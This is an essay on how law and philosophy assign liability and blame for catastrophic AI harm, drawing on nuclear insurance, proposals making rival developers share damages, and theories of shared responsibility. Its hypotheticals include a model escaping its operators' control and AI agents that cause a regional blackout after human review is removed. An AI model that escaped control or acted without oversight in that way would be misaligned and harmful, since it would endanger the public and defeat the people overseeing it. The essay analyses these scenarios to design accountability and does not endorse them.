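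Channelling would spare the families in Dale Power's region most of the argument over shares of the liability, but somebody would have to choose which company pays. Nuclear law charges the operator, which by analogy would be Dale. The Future of Life Institute puts liability on developers instead, arguing that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure against harm on this scale. Developers are probably the better choice when a flaw in a model could affect thousands of customers at once. But a rule that charged only developers would give Dale no reason to restore the engineer's review.

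The scheme does compensate people quickly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, cover was available by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area around Three Mile Island. Insurers advanced living expenses to the families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

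Price-Anderson is much weaker as a charge on risk. The average plant paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for its $500 million of insurance. The retrospective premium is much larger, but it is the same for the best-run reactor as for the worst. Total liability is also capped. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy, and they are right that the industry would not pay the full cost of its worst possible accidents. Supporters reply that victims can at least count on the money below the cap.

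Even if the charge per reactor is equal, what an operator owes depends on what counts as one reactor. Under the Act, a plant with six small reactors of 120 megawatts each would count as one reactor, and its operator would owe up to $165.9 million after an accident, compared with $995.6 million for six large reactors. Whoever set up a pool for AI would have to decide whether to charge by company, by model or by data centre, and developers would have a reason to reorganize around whichever unit cost them least.

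### Oil, banks and insurers

The United States also has a fund for oil spills, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. The tax slightly discourages using oil but does nothing to make shipping it safer, because a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout expects such funds to encourage carelessness more than any other form of insurance does, and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation. The same would be true of a flat tax on computing power that paid for AI disasters.

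Bank deposit insurance comes closer to a charge on risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which repays depositors when an American bank fails, charges banks using a formula that combines several measures of their finances and risk. A bank that takes more risk therefore pays more before anything goes wrong. Regulators can check such a formula against many past bank failures, but they could not do the same with a formula for AI catastrophes because there have been none.

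When an insurance company becomes insolvent, a state guaranty association collects money from other insurers to pay the claims of the failed company's customers. Gil Friedman used these associations as the model for his 2025 proposal on AI.

### Making rivals pay

Under Friedman's *shared residual liability*, a developer that causes a catastrophe pays first. If the damages exceed what it can pay, all the other frontier developers must cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness, whether or not they did anything wrong. Suppose Alder causes $1 trillion of damage and can pay $200 billion. Its four rivals owe the remaining $800 billion. If Birch has a risk score of 4, Cedar has 2 and two smaller developers have 1 each, Birch owes $400 billion, Cedar owes $200 billion and the two smaller developers owe $100 billion each.

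The aim is to make developers watch one another. If Alder has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing this catastrophe, its risk costs Birch an expected $400 million a year. Friedman suggests in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version of the proposal, that developers might agree to share their methods for keeping AI under control. Such methods are easy to copy, so a company can't earn much by selling them, but under this rule it would gain whenever a rival used them. Developers might also agree to outside audits, or insure one another and charge the careless ones more, as many of the largest American law firms do.

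How well this would work depends on how much each developer gains from monitoring the others. Removing Alder's risk would save its four rivals a combined $800 million a year, but the smaller two would save only $100 million each, so they would prefer to leave the monitoring to Birch. Alder also has good commercial reasons not to let Birch inspect its laboratory, so independent auditors are a more realistic option than inspection by competitors.

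The risk score is a weaker part of the plan. Friedman would estimate it from figures such as computing power, the size of a developer's models and its revenue from AI, which are poor measures of catastrophic risk. A developer could lower its score by using less computing power, even if its models remained just as dangerous, but not by testing more carefully.

One objection is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the cost. If Alder knows that its rivals will pay, it may become less careful. Friedman answers that the rivals should pay nothing until Alder has paid out everything it has. Alder then stands to lose as much as it does today, and the rivals cover a loss that would otherwise fall on the victims. He adds that the rivals, unlike the public, are well placed to push Alder to be more careful.

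That is a good answer, but bankrupting Alder could cause other problems. Alder might be close to an important advance in safety, or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology and hire its staff. Friedman therefore considers making the rivals pay earlier, for example once damages pass a fixed amount. Alder could repay them over time and might lose access to government grants.

His reply implies that Alder's own expected bill does not rise at all under the plan, so any extra caution has to come from pressure by its rivals. The plan also needs a court to hold Alder liable, as Friedman acknowledges. It would therefore fail in the worst cases for the same reasons as ordinary lawsuits.

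### Charging for the near miss

Weil would collect the money after a smaller incident, while the company can still pay and the courts still work. He would use *punitive damages*, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. Suppose releasing a model brings a 10 percent chance that it escapes its operators' control and does $10 million of damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that a similar but larger escape does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm from the larger escape is $100 million. If the smaller incident happens, the developer pays $10 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages. Before release, the developer had a 10 percent chance of having to pay that $1 billion, so the expected cost of the punitive damages was $100 million, the same as the expected harm from the larger escape.

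American law does not allow this. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on a disaster that did not happen. Judges also can't announce a new rule before a suitable case reaches them. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

The rule could also lead developers to prevent embarrassing small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only where the best precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the larger one. A court would need good technical evidence to judge that, and an estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

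A harder problem is that some catastrophes may come without a warning. If the smaller incident in the example had a 1 in 10,000 chance instead of 10 percent, the punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion to have the same effect, and the developer again could not pay. Weil accepts that his plan would not work well if warnings were rare, or if executives expected them to be rare. Partly for this reason, he would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could not get insurance for a model would not be allowed to train or release it.

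### Can insurers act as regulators?

Insurance normally makes people less careful, so requiring it may not reduce harm. Trout examines when insurers reduce harm overall by inspecting policyholders, charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. He finds the greatest potential for this in catastrophic accidents that mostly hurt people other than a company's customers, because ordinary competition does little to prevent them. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the private layer of Price-Anderson cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

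Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the main reason AI developers take too little care. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to overconfidence, the race for customers and the benefit rivals get from one company's safety research. But $20 billion is only the limit of what insurers will cover, and inability to pay matters more in larger catastrophes.

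Trout expects that if many companies had to buy $100 million of insurance for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would instead require only the few leading developers to have cover, of perhaps $2 billion or more, for specific catastrophes such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure, and would not let them use their own subsidiaries. Two billion dollars would hardly help the victims of a $1 trillion disaster, so the benefit would have to come from the insurer investigating the danger because it had enough at stake.

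Insurers may not want to cover AI risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes them as withdrawing from it. Insurers told Trout that annual premiums for a few hundred million dollars of cover might be 6 to 10 percent of that amount, and he expects the market to fail above about $500 million. If it does, he suggests that governments encourage developers to insure one another, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers don't.

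Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, which are scarce for AI and soon out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. They want insurers to rely more on tests of current systems and to share data on incidents. They think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for ordinary failures of AI agents by 2030. But insurance depends on most customers not having an accident at once. Three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of business use, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

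Some evidence suggests that insurers can price unfamiliar dangers. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of the premiums they collected that year. Trout finds that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they know about, even if they can't measure them precisely, but fail badly with ones they have not imagined. As a partial remedy, Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government make insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical severe AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

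If insurers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will probably charge by size. Premiums would then discourage developers from expanding but give them little reason to be careful. Trout thinks this would still help, because competition may be making companies release AI too widely as well as too carelessly. Insurers could also refuse to cover a developer that did not take specific precautions. Trout works for a company that specializes in AI insurance and might gain from such a requirement, though it did not fund his study.

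### Mutuals, bonds and the state

Trout prefers a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. The members lose money when one of them has an accident, and they know more about the technology than an outside insurer would. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, expects an AI mutual to enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pay for shared research. Nuclear operators already have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants. Dattani works for the same company as Trout, but the nuclear example suggests that competitors can cooperate in this way.

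A mutual of all the leading developers could also become a cartel. If the law required insurance and only the mutual sold it, established companies could keep out newcomers by refusing to cover them. They might also agree to do too little about safety. Trout points out that courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer of the whole industry could reduce claims by keeping everyone's standards low. Under strict liability, low standards would only bring more claims. Friedman suggests exempting developers' safety agreements from competition law. This exemption would be less dangerous if a regulator had to approve each agreement.

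*Catastrophe bonds* would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put, say, $1 billion into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the trust pays out the money and the investors lose it. Because the money is already in the trust, nobody has to collect it from a bankrupt company. If investors came to believe the yearly chance of a catastrophe had risen from 1 to 2 percent, they would want at least $10 million more in interest on new bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could push developers towards stricter safety standards. But investors know much less about the models than developers do, and Trout and colleagues note that someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance.

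Trout and colleagues want the government to promise to cover larger losses. In return, developers would have to meet security requirements and perhaps pay premiums. Officials could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models. The terms would matter. Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest profit, while the government's support for terrorism insurance is a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good. Tran also sees rivalry between countries as an obstacle to any international fund.

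### Charging for extinction

No fund can compensate anyone for human extinction, so a charge for that risk is useful only if it changes what developers do beforehand. Bonds would not help, because investors have no reason to ask for more interest to cover an event that would kill them. Trout suggests that governments could still charge developers a premium for the risk and spend the money on safety.

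The amount would depend almost entirely on the estimated probability, so whoever made the estimate would in effect decide whether a developer could go on building its models. If a government valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million, a developer that added one in a million to the yearly chance of extinction would owe $8 billion a year. If the government put the added chance at one in 10,000, the developer would owe $800 billion a year, which would probably put it out of business.

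## Does moral responsibility shrink when more people share it?

Blame may have no fixed total to divide, unlike a bill for damages. Suppose ten people push a parked van down a hill onto a man they all want dead, and the van is too heavy for nine people to move. How responsible is each of them for his death?

One view treats responsibility as a fixed total that is divided among everyone involved. If ten people push a van and it kills someone, each bears a tenth of the responsibility for the death, and each would bear a twentieth if a heavier van had needed twenty people to push it. On the other view, each person is fully responsible however many took part. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that responsibility is not a bucket in which less remains once someone has taken some out. Michael Zimmerman argued in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985) that several people can each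 be fully responsible for the same outcome, because a person can be fully responsible without being the only one responsible.

If ten people commit a murder together, holding each of them a tenth responsible seems too lenient, because a murderer could then shed 90 percent of his responsibility by recruiting nine accomplices. Holding each of them fully responsible can seem excessive, because it appears to produce ten times as much blame as if one person had killed the same victim.

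The objection about excess blame is the weaker of the two, because it assumes that people's blame adds up to a total for the event. Several people can each be fully to blame for one event, just as ten witnesses can each see the whole of one accident. Criminal law seems to take the same view. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) points out that murderers do not get shorter sentences merely because there were more of them.

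Compensation is different. If the dead man's family lost $1 million, the ten owe it that sum once between them.

### The pie fallacy

Kaiserman thinks wrongdoers should pay only in proportion to their contribution, but he rejects the idea that there is a fixed total of responsibility to divide, which he calls the "pie fallacy". On his account, a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on how much their action contributed to it, how freely they acted and how well they could have foreseen the result, and not on how responsible anyone else was.

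One way to test this is to replace the other people with something that cannot be responsible. Suppose one person pushed the van and a gust of wind supplied the force that had come from the other nine. If those nine people had lowered the tenth pusher's responsibility by taking some of it themselves, the pusher's responsibility should rise when the wind replaces them. It doesn't seem to, since the pusher did the same thing with the same help.

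Kaiserman applies this method to a harder case. A man lights the fuse of a bomb outside his enemy's house, but the fuse goes out. A passer-by who also hates the victim relights it, and the bomb kills him. The first man seems less responsible than if his own fuse had burned to the end. He seems just as much less responsible if lightning relights the fuse, so the difference does not seem to come from the passer-by taking over part of his responsibility. Kaiserman argues that he is less responsible because the first man's lighting of the fuse was not enough to cause the death, whatever happened next.

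The same reasoning applies to a developer whose AI model helped an attacker build a weapon. The attacker can be fully responsible for the deaths without making the developer any less responsible. If the developer is less responsible, it must be because of its own conduct, for example because its model contributed little or because it could not have foreseen the attack.

### Two assassins

Kaiserman and Zimmerman disagree about people whose contributions were each necessary. The philosopher Bernstein sets out the problem in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* with two assassins who shoot the same victim without knowing about each other. In one version, either bullet would have killed him. In the other, he is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit him. Four ways of measuring each assassin's responsibility give four different patterns.

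| View | Either bullet was enough | Both bullets were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total, divided equally | Half | Half |
| Zimmerman | Full | Full |
| Kaiserman | Full | Partial |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | Half | Full |

Kaiserman reasons that a bullet that was enough on its own to kill caused the whole death, while one that killed only in combination with something else caused part of it. Zimmerman objects that no bullet is enough on its own. The victim also had to be within range and not wearing a bulletproof vest, and nobody thinks that reduces the assassin's responsibility. Kaiserman replies that when people assign responsibility, they treat normal circumstances as background and count only departures from them as causes. A second assassin therefore counts as a cause, but the lack of a vest does not.

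This reply makes responsibility depend on what people regard as normal. Dale Power's decision to stop requiring an engineer's approval counts as a cause of the blackout if utilities normally supervise their AI agents. If unsupervised agents became standard, the missing engineer would count as a background condition, like the missing vest, and Alder and Birch would be more responsible for the same events.

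Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the opposite pattern because it depends on how close each person came to being decisive. Kaiserman accuses them of the pie fallacy, since on their measure an assassin is less responsible if someone else also fires a bullet that would have killed the victim on its own. The accusation seems unfair, because a falling rock that would also have killed the victim lowers the assassin's responsibility by the same amount. The reduction therefore does not come from another person taking a share.

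Bernstein thinks both patterns reflect sound ideas about causation. An assassin whose bullet was enough to kill contributed more if causing something means supplying the force that brings it about, while one whose bullet was indispensable contributed more if it means that the outcome depended on what the person did. She supports the second idea with an example in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children. Four press, but the fifth refuses, and he seems to be a hero because he alone prevented the launch. She knows of no principled way to choose between the two ideas.

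For blame, the first idea is the better guide when each contribution was enough to cause the harm by itself. Bernstein imagines a hundred assassins who each press a button that would launch a missile at the victim even if nobody else pressed theirs, and reports that many people think each assassin is less responsible because there are so many. If they were right, each assassin would have a reason to recruit more, even though the victim would be no safer.

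Bernstein also points out that the assassins could not have known whether their victim was hardy. They did the same thing with the same intention in both versions, so any difference in their responsibility is a matter of luck. Kaiserman accepts that the assassin with the hardy victim may be just as much to *blame* as one who kills alone, even though he is less responsible for the death. In the van case, Kaiserman's measure makes ten people who pushed equally hard each only partly responsible. But each of them intended the whole death, which is a good reason to blame each of them for all of it.

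Measuring contributions is harder than this example suggests. In another of Bernstein's cases, Joe needs $800 for his rent. Two friends owe him $500 each and two owe him $300 each, but nobody pays, and he becomes homeless. The friends with the larger debts seem more responsible, yet no single payment would have covered the rent, so none of the four is a but-for cause. Bernstein doubts that any leading theory of causation captures this difference. The Shapley value, which she does not discuss, captures it by giving a one-third share to each friend who owed $500 and a one-sixth share to each who owed $300.

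The Shapley value does worse with her example of two friends who watch a mugging that they could have stopped only by acting together. One has a black belt in martial arts and the other can't fight. It assigns each friend half the responsibility, though the martial artist seems more responsible. Perhaps that's because people expect more of someone who is more able to help, rather than because of a causal difference.

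### Two buttons

Some people seem responsible for an outcome they did not individually cause. *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio 2004) gives an example in which a chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They can't communicate, but both know what they are supposed to do. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes.

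Each worker can truthfully say that pressing their own button would have changed nothing, because the other button was not pressed. Sartorio thinks both are responsible anyway, since otherwise each worker's wrong would excuse the other's, even though the harm came from nothing else. She then changes the example so that a machine controls the second button and jams. She argues that the remaining worker did not cause this explosion, just as someone who ignores a drowning child does not cause the death if sharks would have prevented any rescue. Whether a person or a machine failed in the other room can't change what the worker caused, so she concludes that the worker in the original example did not cause the explosion either, but is still responsible for it.

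Sartorio argues that the workers' *joint* failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and that each worker is responsible for that joint failure. More generally, she holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it, which need not be their own act.

Sartorio's claim that neither worker caused the explosion is open to dispute. One unpressed button was enough for the explosion, so a supporter of the NESS test could count each worker's failure as a cause. Sartorio answers that this would count far too many omissions as causes, including the failure to swim out among the sharks. But her main point holds under either theory, because when two people both neglect a duty, neither's neglect excuses the other's. If the operators at Alder and Birch could have saved the grid only by both shutting down their agents, and both ignored the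 alarm, neither company could defend itself by pointing to the other's failure.

The jammed button is a problem for Kaiserman, because on his account replacing a person with a machine should make no difference. Sartorio thinks the worker is responsible for the explosion when a colleague also ignored the duty, but not when the button jammed. If she is right, sharing a failure with another wrongdoer can *increase* a person's responsibility. But it is hard to believe that the worker is also more to blame, because the worker ignored the same alarm for the same magazine in both cases.

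### Separating blame from cost

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate what each person is responsible for, how much blame they deserve, and how much they should pay. Each person who pushed the van is responsible for the man's death, not for a tenth of it. Their payments have to add up to the family's $1 million, but their degrees of blame don't have to add up to a fixed total. If one pusher honestly believed that the road below was empty, that person is less to blame, but the other nine are no more to blame as a result.

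A person can play a decisive role in an outcome without being blamed for it. In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, Lagnado and Gerstenberg describe a city council candidate in Walton, Kentucky, who tied with his opponent at 669 votes each. His wife had called ten minutes before the polls closed to say she hadn't had time to vote, and he had told her not to bother. Her vote would have won him the seat, but he didn't blame her.

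The blackout's victims can therefore blame Alder for cutting its safety tests just as much as if Dale had been careful. Dale's carelessness could still reduce what Alder eventually pays.

Whether a small contribution means less blame remains in dispute. For people who plan a killing together, it probably does not. But it is much less plausible that each of a billion drivers is fully responsible for all of climate change. Kaiserman's account gives a sensible answer without assuming a fixed total of responsibility. On this account, each driver's responsibility is small because their contribution is small, and it would be just as small if volcanoes had emitted the rest of the carbon.

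### The trapped miners

Even a fair division of credit can mislead someone who is deciding what to do. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) tested the "share-of-the-total" view that if four people together save a hundred lives, each has saved twenty-five.

In Derek Parfit's First Rescue Mission example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform would provide just enough weight to raise them in a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. The share-of-the-total view credits you with twenty-five lives if you stay and ten if you go, so it implies that you should stay, even though going would raise the total number saved from 100 to 110.

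In the second mission, nobody can replace you, and the hundred will die unless you join. You could instead go elsewhere and save fifty other people by yourself. On this view, you should go, because fifty is more than your share of the hundred, which is twenty-five. But if you do, fifty people survive instead of a hundred.

Parfit answers that you should ask what difference your choice makes. The differences that several people make can add up to more than the whole. The essay *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins the votes of two of the three judges. The debater and those two judges each made the difference between winning and losing, so each of them can claim the entire victory.

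It can also happen that neither person's act makes a difference, as when two people shoot a victim and either bullet would have been enough to kill. Parfit therefore added that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that *together* harm someone, even if the act makes no difference by itself. Like Sartorio, he considers what people did together when their separate acts seem to excuse them.

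### Which kind of credit should donors count?

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, have had a similar debate about charity. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that they should stop measuring their *counterfactual impact*, the difference between the world with them and the world without them, and use Shapley values instead. A reference entry, also titled *Shapley values*, gives two reasons: measuring counterfactual impact can lead several donors to count the same good twice and to coordinate badly.

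Suppose a programme would save six lives but needs grants from two donors, each of whom could instead save four lives alone with the same money. If both support the programme, each has a counterfactual impact of six lives, so together they appear to have saved twelve. A donor who expects the other to stay compares six lives with four and stays too, even though the two donors would save eight lives if both left. Each donor's Shapley value in the programme is only three lives, so donors who compared Shapley values would both leave and save four lives each.

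But suppose the first donor has already paid and can't get the money back. The second donor should join, because joining saves six more lives and leaving saves only four. The Shapley value is still three, so choosing by it leads to the wrong decision, as it does in Parfit's second mission.

Counterfactual impact is therefore the right measure for one person's choice when the others' choices are settled. When donors can plan together, they should compare the results of whole plans, as if the group were a single decision-maker. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for dividing credit without counting any life twice.

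### How people assign blame in groups

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people divide responsibility like a pie. Lagnado and colleagues recruited 40 people online to judge contestants in an imaginary game show. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times within a time limit. Some teams won if any one member succeeded, some needed every member to succeed, and others had mixed rules. Participants first rated how critical one contestant, player A, was to the team under each rule. They then saw the results and rated how responsible A was for the team's win or loss.

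One of the two things that affected the ratings was how close A came to making a difference. In one set of games with the same rule, A's average rating was 48 out of 100 when two teammates' results had to change before A's could matter, and 58 when only one had to change. When A's result was decisive, the ratings were 82 and 90.

The other factor was how critical A had been to the team's success beforehand. In pairs of games where A was equally close to making a difference, average responsibility ratings were higher when A was more critical, at 54 rather than 31 in one pair and 66 rather than 25 in another. How critical A was could even outweigh whether A made a difference. When all four members of a team failed, participants held A more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed than if it had needed only one success, even though A's success would have changed the result only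 in the second case. A formula that combined both factors had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings, compared with 0.77 for closeness to making a difference alone.

Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people do not simply divide a fixed amount of responsibility. The evidence is indirect because participants rated only player A. But they gave A a rating of 54 for a loss that the team would have avoided only if two teammates' results had also changed. If participants had rated those teammates the same way, the three ratings would have totaled about 160.

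*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), an earlier article by the same researchers, reports three experiments on the simpler idea that people divide blame equally among those who failed. In one game, a team of four won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. Participants blamed A more when only C succeeded than when only B did. Three players failed in both cases, so an equal division would have given A a third of the blame each time.

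This rules out equal shares, but not a fixed total. Shapley values, which always add up to one whole loss, follow the same pattern as the participants' judgments. They assign A a sixth of the blame when C succeeded and none when B succeeded, because B's success had already made up for A's failure.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2013 experiment exactly, and 40 people's judgments about a computer game are limited evidence of how a jury would judge a disaster. Later work has extended the approach to other situations. Gerstenberg's recent review, *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition*, describes a model in which people judge causes by imagining how events would otherwise have gone. Gerstenberg reports that the model predicts how responsible people hold someone who helps or hinders another person.

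These experiments show how people assign blame, but not whether they are right to assign it that way. In an earlier game, players guessed the number of triangles in a drawing, and the team won only if every guess was within two of the correct answer. Participants put more blame on a player whose guess was off by four than on one whose guess was off by three, although either guess alone would have lost the game. They may have been right to blame the player with the worse guess more, or they may have confused a lack of skill with responsibility for the loss. A larger experiment could show how common this judgment is, but not whether it is correct. Even if most people did divide blame like a pie, Kaiserman could still argue that doing so is a fallacy.

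## Who is responsible inside an organization when no one controlled the whole?

The ten people who pushed the van all knew what they were doing, but large organizations often do harm that nobody in them intended or saw coming. This happens because one department builds a product, another tests it, a third sells it, and the person who approves it relies on summaries from all three. So many people contribute to an organization's decisions that it can be hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

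Sometimes an organization did wrong, but no member had the knowledge, control or intent that blame requires. This is a real *responsibility gap*. More often, somebody is to blame but outsiders can't find out who. Better records would help them identify that person, but would not close a real gap. In a pure accident, where nobody at Birch could have foreseen how its agents would react to Alder's, there may be no blame to assign to the company or anyone in it.

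Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think people are too quick to conclude that no one is responsible. Thompson largely agrees, and in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he rejects several common excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would, if accepted, excuse everyone who could say it, leaving nobody responsible. "I didn't know" fails if an executive should have expected such mistakes, for example after pressing staff to finish quickly. "I had no choice" usually means the choices were unattractive. Regulators may have had to allow deep-water oil drilling, but they could have made the companies spend more on safety.

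Thompson argues that some responsibility is left over even after investigators have blamed everyone for what they did, because the size of the disaster exceeds the sum of the individual faults. But that would leave a gap only if blame, like damages, had to add up to a fixed total.

### Two crashes and one defendant

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Transportation Committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

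Many people could have intervened. Late in development, engineers extended MCAS to operate at low speeds as well as high ones. According to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, others at Boeing knew about the change, but none of them pointed out its significance to the FAA or the airlines. In a simulator, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation, although federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four. Business Jet Traveler reports that no rule required Boeing to disclose that result, and Boeing did not disclose it. Boeing also did not change the design or the training, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) adds that FAA managers overruled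 their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

Prosecutors charged one employee, Mark Forkner, with fraud. As chief technical pilot, he advised the FAA on what training pilots would need and what their manuals should include. He was not an engineer and had not designed MCAS. In a 2016 chat, he wrote that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" after the simulator behaved as if MCAS had come on at low speed. A Boeing test pilot testified that this was a simulator fault. A senior engineer testified that he later confirmed to Forkner by telephone that MCAS had been changed to work at low speed, but nobody had a record of the call, and the engineering department kept sending Forkner's group a document that omitted the change. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours. Flying reports that one juror saw more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

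The federal appeals court decision *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026) recounts the separate case against Boeing. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA. It agreed to postpone the prosecution for three years if Boeing improved its controls against fraud. Boeing admitted responsibility and paid a $244 million fine as part of a $2.5 billion settlement, which explicitly cleared its senior management. Two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, according to the families' lawyer in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The department then found that Boeing had broken the agreement, but in 2025 it made a new one, for $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the charge. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the appeals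 court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear it.

Boeing therefore accepted responsibility for deception by two employees, only one of whom stood trial, and the jury acquitted him. People were responsible, but this was mostly hard to trace and hard to prove under the law prosecutors chose. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which is hard to prove when many people each failed to pass something on. Ordinary blame requires much less. The engineers who knew of the change could have told the FAA about it. Managers pressed for minimal pilot training, and they should have expected that this pressure, which was not examined at the trial, might lead people to leave things out.

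### Four places to put the blame

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens set out four possible answers in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998).

- **Blame the organization.** It can pay victims and change its procedures, and nobody has to prove which employee knew what. A jury awarded $29 million to the family of one passenger on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. But if only the organization answers, a careless manager may lose nothing.
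- **Blame the top.** Everyone knows who the chief executive is. This is fair when executives knew of the danger or should have known. If they answer only for what they knew, though, they have a reason to stay ignorant.
- **Blame everyone equally.** Boeing's payroll clerks would then be as guilty as the engineers who extended MCAS.
- **Blame each person by their conduct.** Bovens prefers this answer, as Thompson did in 1980. It is the fairest but needs the most evidence, and it can single out whoever left the most embarrassing messages.

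It is probably best to make the organization pay and to judge its members by their conduct. Judging members requires investigators who are willing to name them. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individual, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson objects that a report that blames no individual is a poor guide for future officials.

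The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues would assign duties before anything goes wrong. Every necessary task should have someone responsible for it who has the means to do it. Thompson would similarly appoint named overseers to look for weaknesses in the organization's structure and recommend changes, so that people know whom to blame if a weakness remains. He admits that the overseers' need to be independent conflicts with their need to be well informed, because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with the staff.

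### What rules about decisions can and can't do

Two mathematical results show that any set of decision rules leaves some problem in how responsibility is assigned. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees count a person as responsible for a feature of an outcome if the person helped cause it, as judged by the NESS test, and had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. A *void* is a feature for which nobody is responsible. Suppose two friends forget to agree on which of two cafés to meet at, and they go to different ones. Neither had an option that made a missed meeting less likely, so neither is responsible for it.

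Responsibility is *fragmented* when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is split equally among three candidates: Ben and Alice, who are theorists, and Charlie, who is a statistician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice helped bring about the hiring of a theorist, and could have made that less likely by voting for Charlie. She is not responsible for the hiring of a man, because she voted for the only woman. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a theorist.

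When a group makes a decision, there may be a void, where no one is responsible for some feature of the outcome, or fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features. Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure can rule out both only if one person can force any outcome. They would accept fragmentation rather than voids or such a dictator. That seems right for a company, where one manager can answer for a rushed release date and another for a missing safeguard, although it may be hard to say which is more to blame.

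In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study people who decide in turn, each knowing what the others have already done. They use a stricter definition: a person is responsible only if at some point they could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. Responsibility is *diffused* if two or more people are responsible in this sense. If the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure because either could have made it law.

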